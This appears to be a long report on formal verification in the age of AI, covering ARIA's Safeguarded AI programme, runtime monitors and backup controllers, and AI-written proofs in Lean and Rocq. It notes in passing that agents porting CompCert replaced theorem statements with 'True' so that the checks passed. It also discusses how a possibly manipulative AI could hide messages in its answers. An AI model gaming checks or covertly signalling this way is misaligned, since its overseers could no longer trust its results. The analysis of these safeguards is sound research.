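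Money could also pay for engineering, which may need fewer specialists than it used to. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 questions, only 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months, using Anthropic's Claude Code to write the program. Bak is an expert in this field, so the result doesn't show that a beginner could do the same. But his group's older tool nnenum, which won in 2020 and doesn't use a GPU, came eleventh.

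Plenty of such work remains. Daggitt (2026) points out that merely writing down a network with tens of millions of parameters can crash a proof assistant, which makes it hard to combine a proof about a network with proofs about the software around it. Until 2026, the competition's standard specification language couldn't express properties that compare two networks. These are ordinary engineering problems, and a few well-funded teams could probably solve them.

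It is harder to say whether money could produce networks that are both capable and easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, one of the best networks trained to be verifiable labels 84% of pictures correctly. For 66% of pictures, its label provably stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57% and 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 95% correctly. Few companies would accept a much worse product in return for the guarantee.

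The number of researchers doesn't show whether the field lacks money or results. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) found 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 that met their criteria, with little growth from year to year. Their search was narrow and would have missed much of the work on robustness. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 competition had eleven.

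For language models, a lack of results seems the better explanation to the extent that specifications are the obstacle. Funders could pay people to write narrow rules that a program can check, such as "never reveal a customer's password". But the company could then run that program on every reply and block the ones that fail, which works for a model of any size and needs no proof about the network. A proof would still be useful where blocking an output is itself dangerous, as in an aircraft that needs an instruction immediately. For most chatbots, blocking a reply does little harm, so a proof often adds least for the properties that are easiest to specify.

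## Safeguarded AI, the British programme for AI with guarantees

In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme to develop AI systems with proven limits on the harm they can do. Because large neural networks are difficult to verify, its first director hoped to check what a network proposed to do instead. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's £18 million machine-learning award because it expected ordinary AI progress to supply the same abilities. The programme now applies its work mainly to cybersecurity, where proofs have worked before. Those proofs cover the software around an AI system, not how the system itself behaves.

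### A specification, a world model and a verifier

The fullest account of the underlying idea is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), who include the well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative guarantee made from three parts:

- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
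- The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The verifier produces a proof or a bound showing how well the system meets the specification within the world model.

The world model is the main addition to ordinary verification. Proofs about image classifiers cover only a network's inputs and outputs, which isn't enough for a proof about harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Specifications, for example, range from the opinions of human judges to a complete description of everything people might want. Engineers already write limited rules by hand for drones and other machines, but nobody knows how to write anything close to a complete description.

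The verifier's guarantees also vary in strength. For a power grid whose frequency has to stay within a safe range, they might look like this:

| Guarantee | Example | What could still happen, if the world model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | The frequency never leaves its range | Nothing bad |
| Sound bound | The chance of it leaving its range today is at most 0.1% | It may leave its range, but the chance is no higher than that |
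| Converging estimate | The chance is about 0.1%, and more computing would bring the estimate closer to the truth | The present estimate may be much too low |

Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a proof, a sound bound, or at least an estimate with a known margin of error.

### A controller for a power grid

Suppose an operator wants an AI system to run the batteries that keep a grid's frequency near 50 hertz. The frequency falls when people use more power than the generators supply, and rises when they use less. The numbers in this example are invented, and a real grid would need a much more detailed model.

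Let x be the difference from 50 hertz. Each second, the controller uses the batteries to change the frequency by u, which can be at most 0.10 in either direction. Changes in demand and wind also move the frequency, by d. The world model is

next x = x + u + d, where −0.06 ≤ d ≤ 0.06

and the specification is that x always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The model doesn't predict d or give it a probability. It allows every value in the range, so the proof has to cover the worst one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour the same way, since nobody can predict it accurately.

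The AI system is a large neural network that is good at trading electricity, and nobody can verify it. The engineers therefore follow Nora Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's 2026 plan, and use the network as the main controller, alongside a runtime monitor and a backup controller.

The backup is a few lines of code that push the frequency towards 50 hertz as hard as necessary, up to the limit of 0.10. If x is more than 0.10 from zero, its distance from zero shrinks by at least 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.04, even after the worst disturbance. If x is closer than that, the backup cancels it, and the disturbance leaves x at most 0.06 from zero. So if the grid starts within its limits, the backup can always keep it there.

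Every second, the monitor checks whether the network's proposal satisfies

|x + u| + 0.06 ≤ 0.5

If it does, the proposal goes ahead. If not, the backup acts instead. Suppose x is 0.40 and the network proposes to raise it by 0.08 because electricity prices are high. x could then reach 0.54, so the monitor blocks the proposal, and the backup brings x down to 0.36 or less. If the network had proposed raising x by 0.02, x could have reached at most 0.48, and the monitor would have allowed it.

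The next value of x is within the limits whichever controller acts. If the grid starts within the limits, every later value is also within them, by induction. The proof doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the network can be any size.

The guarantee depends on the world model. Suppose x is −0.40 when a large power station fails, and the frequency drops by 0.30 in one second. Even with the full correction, x ends up at −0.60. The proof contains no mistake, but the engineers didn't allow for a disturbance that large. They could widen the range of d to 0.30. This would make the guarantee more trustworthy, but the system would be more expensive because it would need batteries that can correct 0.30 a second, three times as much as before.

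Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for a faulty model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets its specification within the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million each second, the guarantee is about 92% for a day and practically zero for a year. The grid may still run for the whole year, since an error in the model may do no harm, but the guarantee is useless over that period. To guarantee 99% for a year, ε would have to be about one in three billion. Engineers can't prove the value of ε, so they have to estimate it from records and their own judgement.

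### The gatekeeper plan

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who goes by "davidad", was the programme's first director. His *Safeguarded AI* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", a workflow that would let people benefit from powerful AI without giving it freedom to act. The powerful AI would help experts write world models and specifications, train narrower AI systems for particular jobs, and search for proofs that those systems were safe. A small, separately verified program would check the proofs.

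He divided the programme into three areas and gave each an objection to refute.

| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | Software that lets experts without mathematical training write models and specifications | ARIA expanded it |
| Machine learning | AI systems that provably meet a specification would not be competitive | A simulated controller with proven bounds that outperforms uncertified ones | ARIA cancelled it |
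| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation using one in its real operations | ARIA redirected it to cybersecurity |

Dalrymple wanted applications where scientists already understood the system, its behaviour was reasonably predictable, and an existing method provided a baseline to beat. His candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. After publishing the first version of the plan, he relaxed the standard of proof to allow estimates that would become correct only with unlimited computing, provided the researchers used adversarial training, which deliberately looks for failures.

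The tools area began with theory. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures fit together. ARIA asked the researchers for a single "dissertation-length definition" of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and proofs. Few people can do this work, so this part of the programme depended very heavily on experts.

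Dalrymple's larger political aim was for countries and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the worst danger had passed. He modelled how they would decide. He thought people expected this approach to require about 30 years of research and to earn about 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI, and nobody would want an agreement on those terms. He hoped a successful programme would change the expectations to 13 years and 6%, which in his model would make cooperating rational for each player as long as the others cooperated too. This was the most fragile part of the plan, because the figures were assumptions and the players would still have to give up 94% of the profits for 13 years.

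### Why ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

The machine-learning part of the programme required training AI systems to write world models, reason about probabilities and find safety proofs. It also required a way to train controllers that perform well and are easy to verify. ARIA planned to give all of this work to one organisation, but first offered grants to up to five teams to spend three and a half months each writing a full proposal (ARIA, 2025).

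ARIA published the call for the main award, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), in June. The winner had to be a British non-profit with world-class cybersecurity and raise at least £3.6 million from other funders. Applicants could use up to ten pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for those about governance, security, recruitment and money. ARIA was trying to found an institution as well as pay for research, and the institution would have had to keep up with AI companies for two years on a small budget.

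ARIA never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He had come to think he would probably choose none of the applicants, because a dedicated team was worth much less if these abilities would "come online soon by default". When he told ARIA's chief technology officer this, the officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

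Ammann attributes the wider change of direction to AI progressing faster than expected and timely international agreement on a gatekeeper becoming less likely. She therefore wanted the programme to make society more resilient to AI instead of waiting for an agreement. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that the original plan had considered it possible that companies would not make dangerous AI openly available, and that AI progress had ruled this out. A gatekeeper gives little protection if people can use an equally powerful AI without one.

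ARIA moved the £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, from machine learning to mathematical tools because it expected AI companies to do the machine learning at their own expense. This is nearly the reverse of CSIRO's decision to drop the seL4 group in favour of AI.

### From power grids to hackers

Before the new plan came out in May 2026, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser and Ammann, who had helped him run it from the start, became its director. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications such as grids, though it let the first-round projects finish. In one of those projects, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of what they do.

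ARIA chose cybersecurity because AI was making attacks cheaper, and because DARPA's HACMS programme had already succeeded there. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, became ARIA's chief executive around this time.

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offers £20 million. ARIA planned to pay three to six teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and one independent team to attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks writing and verifying a component, the attackers spend a week trying to break it, and everyone then reviews the results and chooses a harder target. ARIA pays for the attacks because a specification may be incomplete.

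Possible targets include remote-login software, the gateways that protect critical infrastructure, and proof checkers themselves. ARIA expects that AI systems searching for proofs will find any flaw that would let a checker accept a false one. Another possible target is the software and hardware that run AI models for customers, where a proof might show that nobody can steal a model's parameters or that one customer can't read another's conversations.

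The budget shows how far proof has moved towards scaling with computing power. Each building team gets about £2.5 to £3.5 million and typically has two to four people. ARIA expects a team to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average cycle. About seven cycles fit between September 2026 and the programme's end in November 2027, so computing could cost up to £1.4 million, or 40 to 56% of a team's funding. By contrast, the seL4 team's costs were mostly for skilled labour.

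ARIA's estimate of the benefits is less convincing. ARIA starts with an annual cyberattack cost of several trillion pounds, counts the 30 to 40% that doesn't depend on deceiving people or compromising suppliers, and concludes that a robust solution would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year. That would be right only if proofs prevented nearly all of those losses and cheaper methods prevented none.

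There are no results to judge yet. ARIA had planned to start the first projects in September 2026, but in early December it still promised on the *Safeguarded AI* funding page to announce the successful teams "in the coming months". It was also accepting further applications and reviewing them every quarter.

### Can a proof about a model protect the world?

Critics had attacked the framework before ARIA changed course. Andrew Dickson argued that any proof would cover only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. He also thought a useful model would need detailed data about starting conditions, which people usually can't collect.

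Ammann quotes and answers him in her post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that no model matches the world exactly, but replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model may correctly show that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. Such a cautious model can also work with less data about the starting conditions. If events depart from the model, a runtime monitor can detect this and switch control to a backup.

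The grid example gives each of them some support. Engineers can use years of records to estimate how much demand can change in a second, so they may well find a range they can trust. But the monitor would detect the loss of the power station only after the frequency had dropped, too late for the backup to keep it within limits.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, commented under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that cautious models could still yield useful guarantees. He added that a real guarantee would make it pointless to plan to monitor the system. The first objection is fair where the possible disturbances are so large or varied that no affordable backup could handle them. The second seems unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and the monitor checks the model.

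### Whether the difficulty has only moved

Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and thinks it belongs in a portfolio of safety methods, but in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) he complains that its advocates promise too much. He argues that even a fairly small language model is far too large to verify. Adding a world model, he says, doesn't solve the problem because "you've just moved it around a bit", and somebody has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather researchers spent that time working out directly what could go wrong.

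Ammann largely agrees about large networks, and says that the framework isn't meant to prove things about them. On the world model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated and dangerous plan only if it can predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because the AI system's knowledge might be in a form that people can't read or check. A dangerous system also needs only one plan to work, whereas a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do.

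Moving a difficulty can still be worthwhile. In the grid example, it replaces a hopeless question about a neural network with a question about the largest likely disturbance, which grid engineers can study.

DNA synthesis is a harder case. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both contributed to the framework, had proposed machines that could provably make only safe DNA. Hatfield-Dodds objected that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann suggests proving only that none of a virus's proteins can help it enter a human cell, though she concedes that this test would also rule out some useful gene therapies. Omohundro replied that he had meant only a machine that refuses to make any sequence not on a safety board's approved list. Engineers could specify such a machine fairly easily, but Hatfield-Dodds is right in this case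 that the hard part has only moved to the board, which would still have to work out which sequences are safe.

### The missing physical example

Dickson's other main objection is that nobody has a comparable proof for any physical system in use. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would run correctly, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. The Airbus and seL4 successes fit his description, since those proofs are also about software.

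Ammann replies that Dickson is asking for certainty that the framework doesn't promise. Proof that the chance of failure is at most 1% would be useful, and so would a guarantee that lasted only a short time, if a backup could take over when it ran out. She also says that aviation, railways and self-driving cars offer useful applications now or in the near future. To show that a simplified model can be good enough, she points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned in a simulation and beats most people. But she notes that nobody has proved how large the simulation's errors can be. The robot is therefore evidence that simplified models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee.

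Hatfield-Dodds called the framework "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another reader objected that the framework was less than a year old and that ARIA was paying for projects that would test it. That defence was reasonable at the time, but it has become weaker since ARIA dropped the second round of physical applications, which would have included the most direct tests.

He also noticed that advocates talk about closed, well-understood settings when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann accepts the limit on scope. She thinks the framework suits grids and supply chains but not chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what counts as safe. But she argues that many narrow applications could add up to a lot of protection, especially if they secured the infrastructure that a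 hostile AI might attack.

Ammann offers one way to use an AI system that might be trying to manipulate people. Critics worry that such a system could hide a message or a dangerous side effect in an otherwise correct solution. She proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The system could then only give that answer or refuse, so it could convey at most one bit of information. But most practical problems have many acceptable answers. For those problems, she suggests limiting how much information the AI's choice of answer can carry, which gives a weaker guarantee.

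### How far ARIA retreated

Cancelling the £18 million award was probably a good decision, because a public funder gains little by paying for abilities that much richer companies are about to develop anyway. The forecast has held up well for proofs about software, since general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI were writing long compiler proofs by 2026. The forecast is less certain for the controllers that perform well and are easy to verify. Networks trained to be verifiable are still much less accurate than ordinary ones, and AI companies have little commercial reason to close that gap.

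Moving the money to tools also makes sense if AI takes over the search for proofs. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions. People will still have to check these, because agents can change what is being proved, as they did in the port of CompCert when they replaced theorem statements with "True". The new plan therefore includes tools that help people find hidden assumptions and surprising cases. ARIA is leaving much of the scaling to industry and paying for the part that still needs experts, whereas funders of speech recognition chose the method that scaled without them.

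But ARIA has also retreated from guarantees about what AI systems do. A proof that a server keeps customers' conversations separate doesn't limit what the model tells each customer. An AI agent in a verified sandbox may still misuse anything it has permission to access. ARIA says its belief in the original vision hasn't changed, and Ammann still lists energy grids and medical devices among later targets. She has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

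ARIA gave reasons of timing and politics for the change and reported no failed attempt to give a physical AI system a guarantee, so the change is only weak evidence that the framework can't work. The cybersecurity projects won't settle whether it can either, because Dickson never doubted that people could prove things about software. To answer him, somebody would have to pay for something like the grid controller, run it on real equipment, and record how often something happened that the model had ruled out.

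## Proofs written by AI since 2025

In 2025 AI agents could write proofs for the proof assistant Lean, but an expert who supervised one agent thought he would have finished sooner by hand. In August 2026 a team of agents took 11 days to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. That October, Anthropic and the verification start-up Theorem announced proofs that programs built on 123 open-source libraries never crash, under stated conditions. Writing proofs now depends mainly on computing power, but specialists still have to choose what to prove, build the mathematical models that proofs rely on, and check that a theorem means what people think it means.

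### Propose, check, retry

An agent writes a proof by trial and error. Suppose it has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. It writes the numbers as 2a and 2b and their sum as 2(a + b). The proof assistant rejects this because the agent gave no reason why 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), and displays that equation in the error message. The agent adds the distributive law, and the proof assistant accepts the proof.

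Mike Dodds describes this loop in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, about his trial of Anthropic's agent Claude Code. Lean is so strict that it is hard for people to use, but he thinks the strictness helps an agent because every failure comes with detailed feedback.

The checker matters more as proofs get longer. Suppose a proof needs 1,000 intermediate theorems and a model has a 95% chance of proving each one correctly. Without a checker, the chance that all 1,000 proofs are correct is

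0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²³

and an expert would have to read everything to find the 50 or so mistakes. With a checker, the agent learns which proofs failed and repeats only those. If every attempt has the same chance of success, it needs about 1,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,053 attempts. A much weaker model, with a 10% chance, would need about 10,000. That would take more computer time, but no more of the expert's time.

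This is why proof writing now scales with compute. Many agents can work on different theorems at once, and a funder can buy more attempts today, whereas a new proof engineer needs training. The calculation is optimistic, though, since a model may fail in the same way every time, and no number of attempts will prove a false theorem. An agent can also satisfy the checker by changing the theorem, as some did while porting CompCert. People therefore have to settle the statement in advance and prevent the agents from changing it.

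### What agents could do in 2025

Dodds asked Claude Code to formalise a paper he had co-written in 2009 on concurrent programs. He told the agent which stage to work on next and wrote almost no Lean himself. About halfway through the plan, he had 2,535 lines of Lean, roughly half of them proof.

Most tasks needed a correction or two, and sometimes the agent kept trying the same failed strategy. In the worst mistakes, which were rare, the agent misunderstood a concept in a way that caused no error in Lean, wrote the misunderstanding into its comments, and later relied on those comments. Dodds needed his own experience of theorem proving to notice and undo the damage. Because of these mistakes, he thought using the agent had been "way slower" than working by hand. But Claude Code was not designed for theorem proving, and he predicted that Sutton's bitter lesson would apply to formal methods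 too.

Other results from the period were similar. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote Lean code that compiled in only 12.5% of cases on VeriBench, a set of 113 tasks that involve writing programs with proofs. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that in July 2025 it took four person-weeks to prove that every accepted transaction can pay its fees in a model of the firm's blockchain. Agents at the time were much less effective at such work than later ones.

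### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him a year to repair. A computer can check such a proof only after someone writes out every step and all the earlier mathematics it uses. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a community project to do this in 2024, and mathematicians expected it to take years.

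Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude formalized a proof of the theorem between 7 and 17 August 2026. Dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, over five times as much as Mathlib, the main community library of mathematics in Lean. They proved 30,300 intermediate theorems and used 29,500 of them. Buzzard commented that such machine-written mathematics is "now robust enough to be built upon".

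The first attempts had failed because, according to Anthropic, the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform designed by the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng and his collaborators at Columbia University. It keeps a map of which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can see what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, so that agents can find and reuse one another's results. Peng occasionally gave instructions about priorities, such as asking for a particular theorem soon, but little other mathematical help.

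The agents produced about six billion output tokens. At $30 per million, the price assumed earlier for the CompCert port, that would cost $180,000, not counting input. Smaller projects need much less. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

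Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable case for AI proof because its specification is one line long, and software rarely comes with one that short. A program compared the agents' statement of the theorem with the one already in Mathlib and confirmed that they matched.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and Theorem avoided most of the work of writing specifications by using existing tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that finds bugs in open-source software by fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each test has an entry point, a piece of code that takes some bytes and passes them to the library being tested. A test for an image library, for example, might try to open the bytes as a picture.

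For Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the team turned such tests into theorems about the compiled programs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes what they proved. In simplified form, the theorem for each of the 239 entry points is:

for every input d smaller than 64 MB, program(d) exits normally

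Exiting normally means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion (assertions are checks that programmers write into their own code). A fuzzer can try billions of inputs, but the theorem covers so many that their number has more than 150 million digits.

Claude wrote the proofs and the proof assistant Rocq checked them, in a project lasting a few weeks. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 lines per instruction. That proof is 14 times as long as the entire 2009 version of CompCert, including the compiler.

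The theorems are about machine code for RISC-V processors, so nobody has to trust the compiler, and one mathematical model of the processor works for programs written in any language. However, the proofs have to deal with far more detail than proofs about C code would.

While trying to prove that a set of programs never crash, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Bug reports like these make the benefit of the work easier to see than usual, because nobody sees a failure that was avoided.

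The team also tried to prove some stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the format's published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account, the team ran over 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time and differed for about 850 programs. According to OpenNET, these were known edge cases.

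### What a no-crash proof leaves out

The 239 theorems assume that each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and includes all of its library code in one file. They also depend on models of Linux and the processor, and don't cover faulty hardware. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library separately. A program can also call a library in ways that the test never does.

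Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs, which break the unwritten rules for how a program should work, rarely cause failures that automated tools can detect. For example, a payment program may send money to the wrong account and still exit normally.

Some of the proofs cover programs that Claude had first repaired. A no-crash theorem is a poor check on a repair, because a patch that made a library reject every file would also prevent crashes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated security flaws. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without also changing how the program behaved. The success rate is probably better for ordinary bugs, but maintainers would still have to review each patch. Anthropic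 is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and has invited outsiders to check them.

Two projects that followed within three weeks removed some of these limits. On 30 October, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete run of a Linux program on an x86 processor. The program uses the standard C library found on most Linux systems, which is much harder to reason about. Its routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions on the team's chosen processor, compared with 14 for the equivalent in a simpler RISC-V library. Leip's team started in mid-September, using AI models with expert guidance. The proof still assumes that processor and a single thread.

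*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google DeepMind's agents proved security properties that go far beyond the absence of crashes for libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One property, forward secrecy, means that a thief who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation can become private again after a theft. The proofs apply to the unmodified machine code. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications. Once people had approved the specifications, other agents searched for proofs without help.

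### A cost comparison

To estimate how much cheaper AI has made proof, one can compare a typical program from the Anthropic project with seL4, whose specifications and proof took 11.5 person-years. The comparison needs several assumptions:

- A specialist costs $200,000 a year.
- Claude's proofs cost 1.5 cents a line. Ebner's proof about a JavaScript engine works out at that rate under the token prices assumed earlier, and the Fermat proof at 1.4 cents, counting output only.
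- All 15 people who signed Anthropic's announcement worked on the project full time for six weeks, and their time divides evenly among the 239 entry points.
- A line of C becomes three machine instructions, so 18,000 instructions correspond to 6,000 lines of C.

| | seL4, by hand | A no-crash proof, by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Size of program | 8,700 lines of C | About 6,000 lines of C |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 600,000 lines |
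| Specialists' time | 11.5 person-years | About two working days |
| Cost of specialists | $2.3 million | $1,450 |
| Cost of computing | Negligible | $9,000 |
| Total cost per line of C | About $260 | About $1.70 |

On these assumptions, the AI proof costs about 150 times less per line. If computing cost ten times as much as assumed, the AI proof would still be about 17 times cheaper. The table leaves out the nine person-years that the seL4 team spent on reusable tools, and any earlier work on the tools that Claude used.

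But the two proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires, whatever requests programs make. The Anthropic proofs show only that programs don't crash, which would be true even of a program that ignored its input and stopped at once. Specialists could also have proved the absence of crashes by hand for much less than $260 a line, and for some programs Astrée, the analyser that Airbus uses, does something similar automatically. So the table overstates how much AI has cut the cost of proving any one property. The Anthropic proofs are harder in one respect, though, because they cover compiled code rather than C.

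### Proving the wrong theorem

When Claude writes the program, the specification and the proof, all three can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Both work for Runtime Verification, a firm that sells verification services and benefits if people believe this, but much of their evidence comes from academic tests.

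One of their examples starts from a mistake in school algebra. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 5 × 9 = 45. Researchers gave an AI system the false claim that it is 51, and asked for a formal version. The system wrote:

for every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51

No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement is true only because its condition is never met. A proof assistant would still accept a proof of it, and a reader who glanced at the theorem could easily miss the words "natural number".

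Such errors are common. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematics. Lean accepted 89.5% of them as well-formed, but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In another test, AI models wrote TLA+ descriptions of real systems, which scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe the database Etcd, it largely reproduced a specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd. A second AI model can catch some of these errors, but in a third study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications.

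The best reply to this criticism is to take the specification from a source that the agent didn't write. Anthropic and Theorem used existing tests and a published standard, and the Fermat team used Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Proving properties of the compiled program also removes the risk that an AI's description leaves out part of the code. Where people need a separate model, they can run it and the program on the same inputs and compare the results, as AWS does for Cedar. None of this helps much with a new program whose requirements nobody has written down.

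Proof attempts can also be useful when the specification is imperfect. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude to formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that these bugs were real and object only to treating the exercise as evidence that the remaining code is correct.

### Theorems that nobody has time to review

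De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that nobody would read proofs about programs. Nobody will read 180 million lines of Rocq either, but the proof checker can verify them, so the harder problem is finding people to read the theorems.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people trusted CompCert and seL4 partly because researchers had staked their reputations on the proofs, and others had reviewed the work at length or built on it. Few people would spend years proving something trivial, but when a proof takes a weekend, its existence no longer suggests that an expert thought the theorem worth proving. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software tenfold and the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, far more than reviewers can handle. Outsiders can easily check a bug report, by contrast.

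He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved. A case from the blockchain industry supports him. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a collaboration to verify "all of the core RV-64 chips" of its SP1 Hypercube system. After a bug was found, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the proofs had established strong security properties, but only for certain parts of the system.

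Leip responds to the general worry by arguing that the parts people must review are much smaller than the proofs, and that some of them, such as the checker and the processor model, need to be examined only once. In the Signal project, for example, 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. At an assumed 200 lines an hour, one person could read the 26,000 lines in 130 hours, while reading the proofs would take about 18 years of full-time work.

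Reviewers may not need to be proof engineers. AI models wrote most of the proofs for *libshrincs* (2026), a cryptographic library intended for Bitcoin, under human guidance. The developer then published a tutorial that teaches people who don't know Rocq to check whether the definitions and assumptions are right. This could widen the pool of reviewers considerably, though they would still need to understand cryptography.

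People increasingly don't read the code, so doing without proof wouldn't restore the trust that came from reading it. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, gives this as one reason for the new interest in verification. Programmers understand less about a program an agent wrote, so they need another reason to believe it works.

### A bug underneath a verified program

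Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a program for compressing files, and proved theorems about it in Lean. One of the main theorems, for data smaller than a gigabyte, is

decompress(compress(data)) = data

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger describes giving Claude a copy of lean-zip without its theorems or documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know about the proofs. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and tried 105 million inputs. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

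The cause was an overflow like the one in binary search. To store n bytes, the runtime asks for 24 + n bytes of memory. A computer with 64-bit numbers starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴, so if a file says that it contains 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the sum becomes

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) − 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime then allocates about 23 bytes but lets the program write far more. A crafted 156-byte file was enough to trigger the error. Claude also crashed lean-zip with a file that had a false size. That fault was in the archive header parser, which nobody had proved anything about.

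The pattern is the same as in the Csmith tests of CompCert, where the bugs were outside the verified optimisation passes. This pattern is good evidence that proof works where people apply it. But an attacker can exploit a bug in any part of a program, so a user who had heard that lean-zip was "verified" would have been just as exposed.

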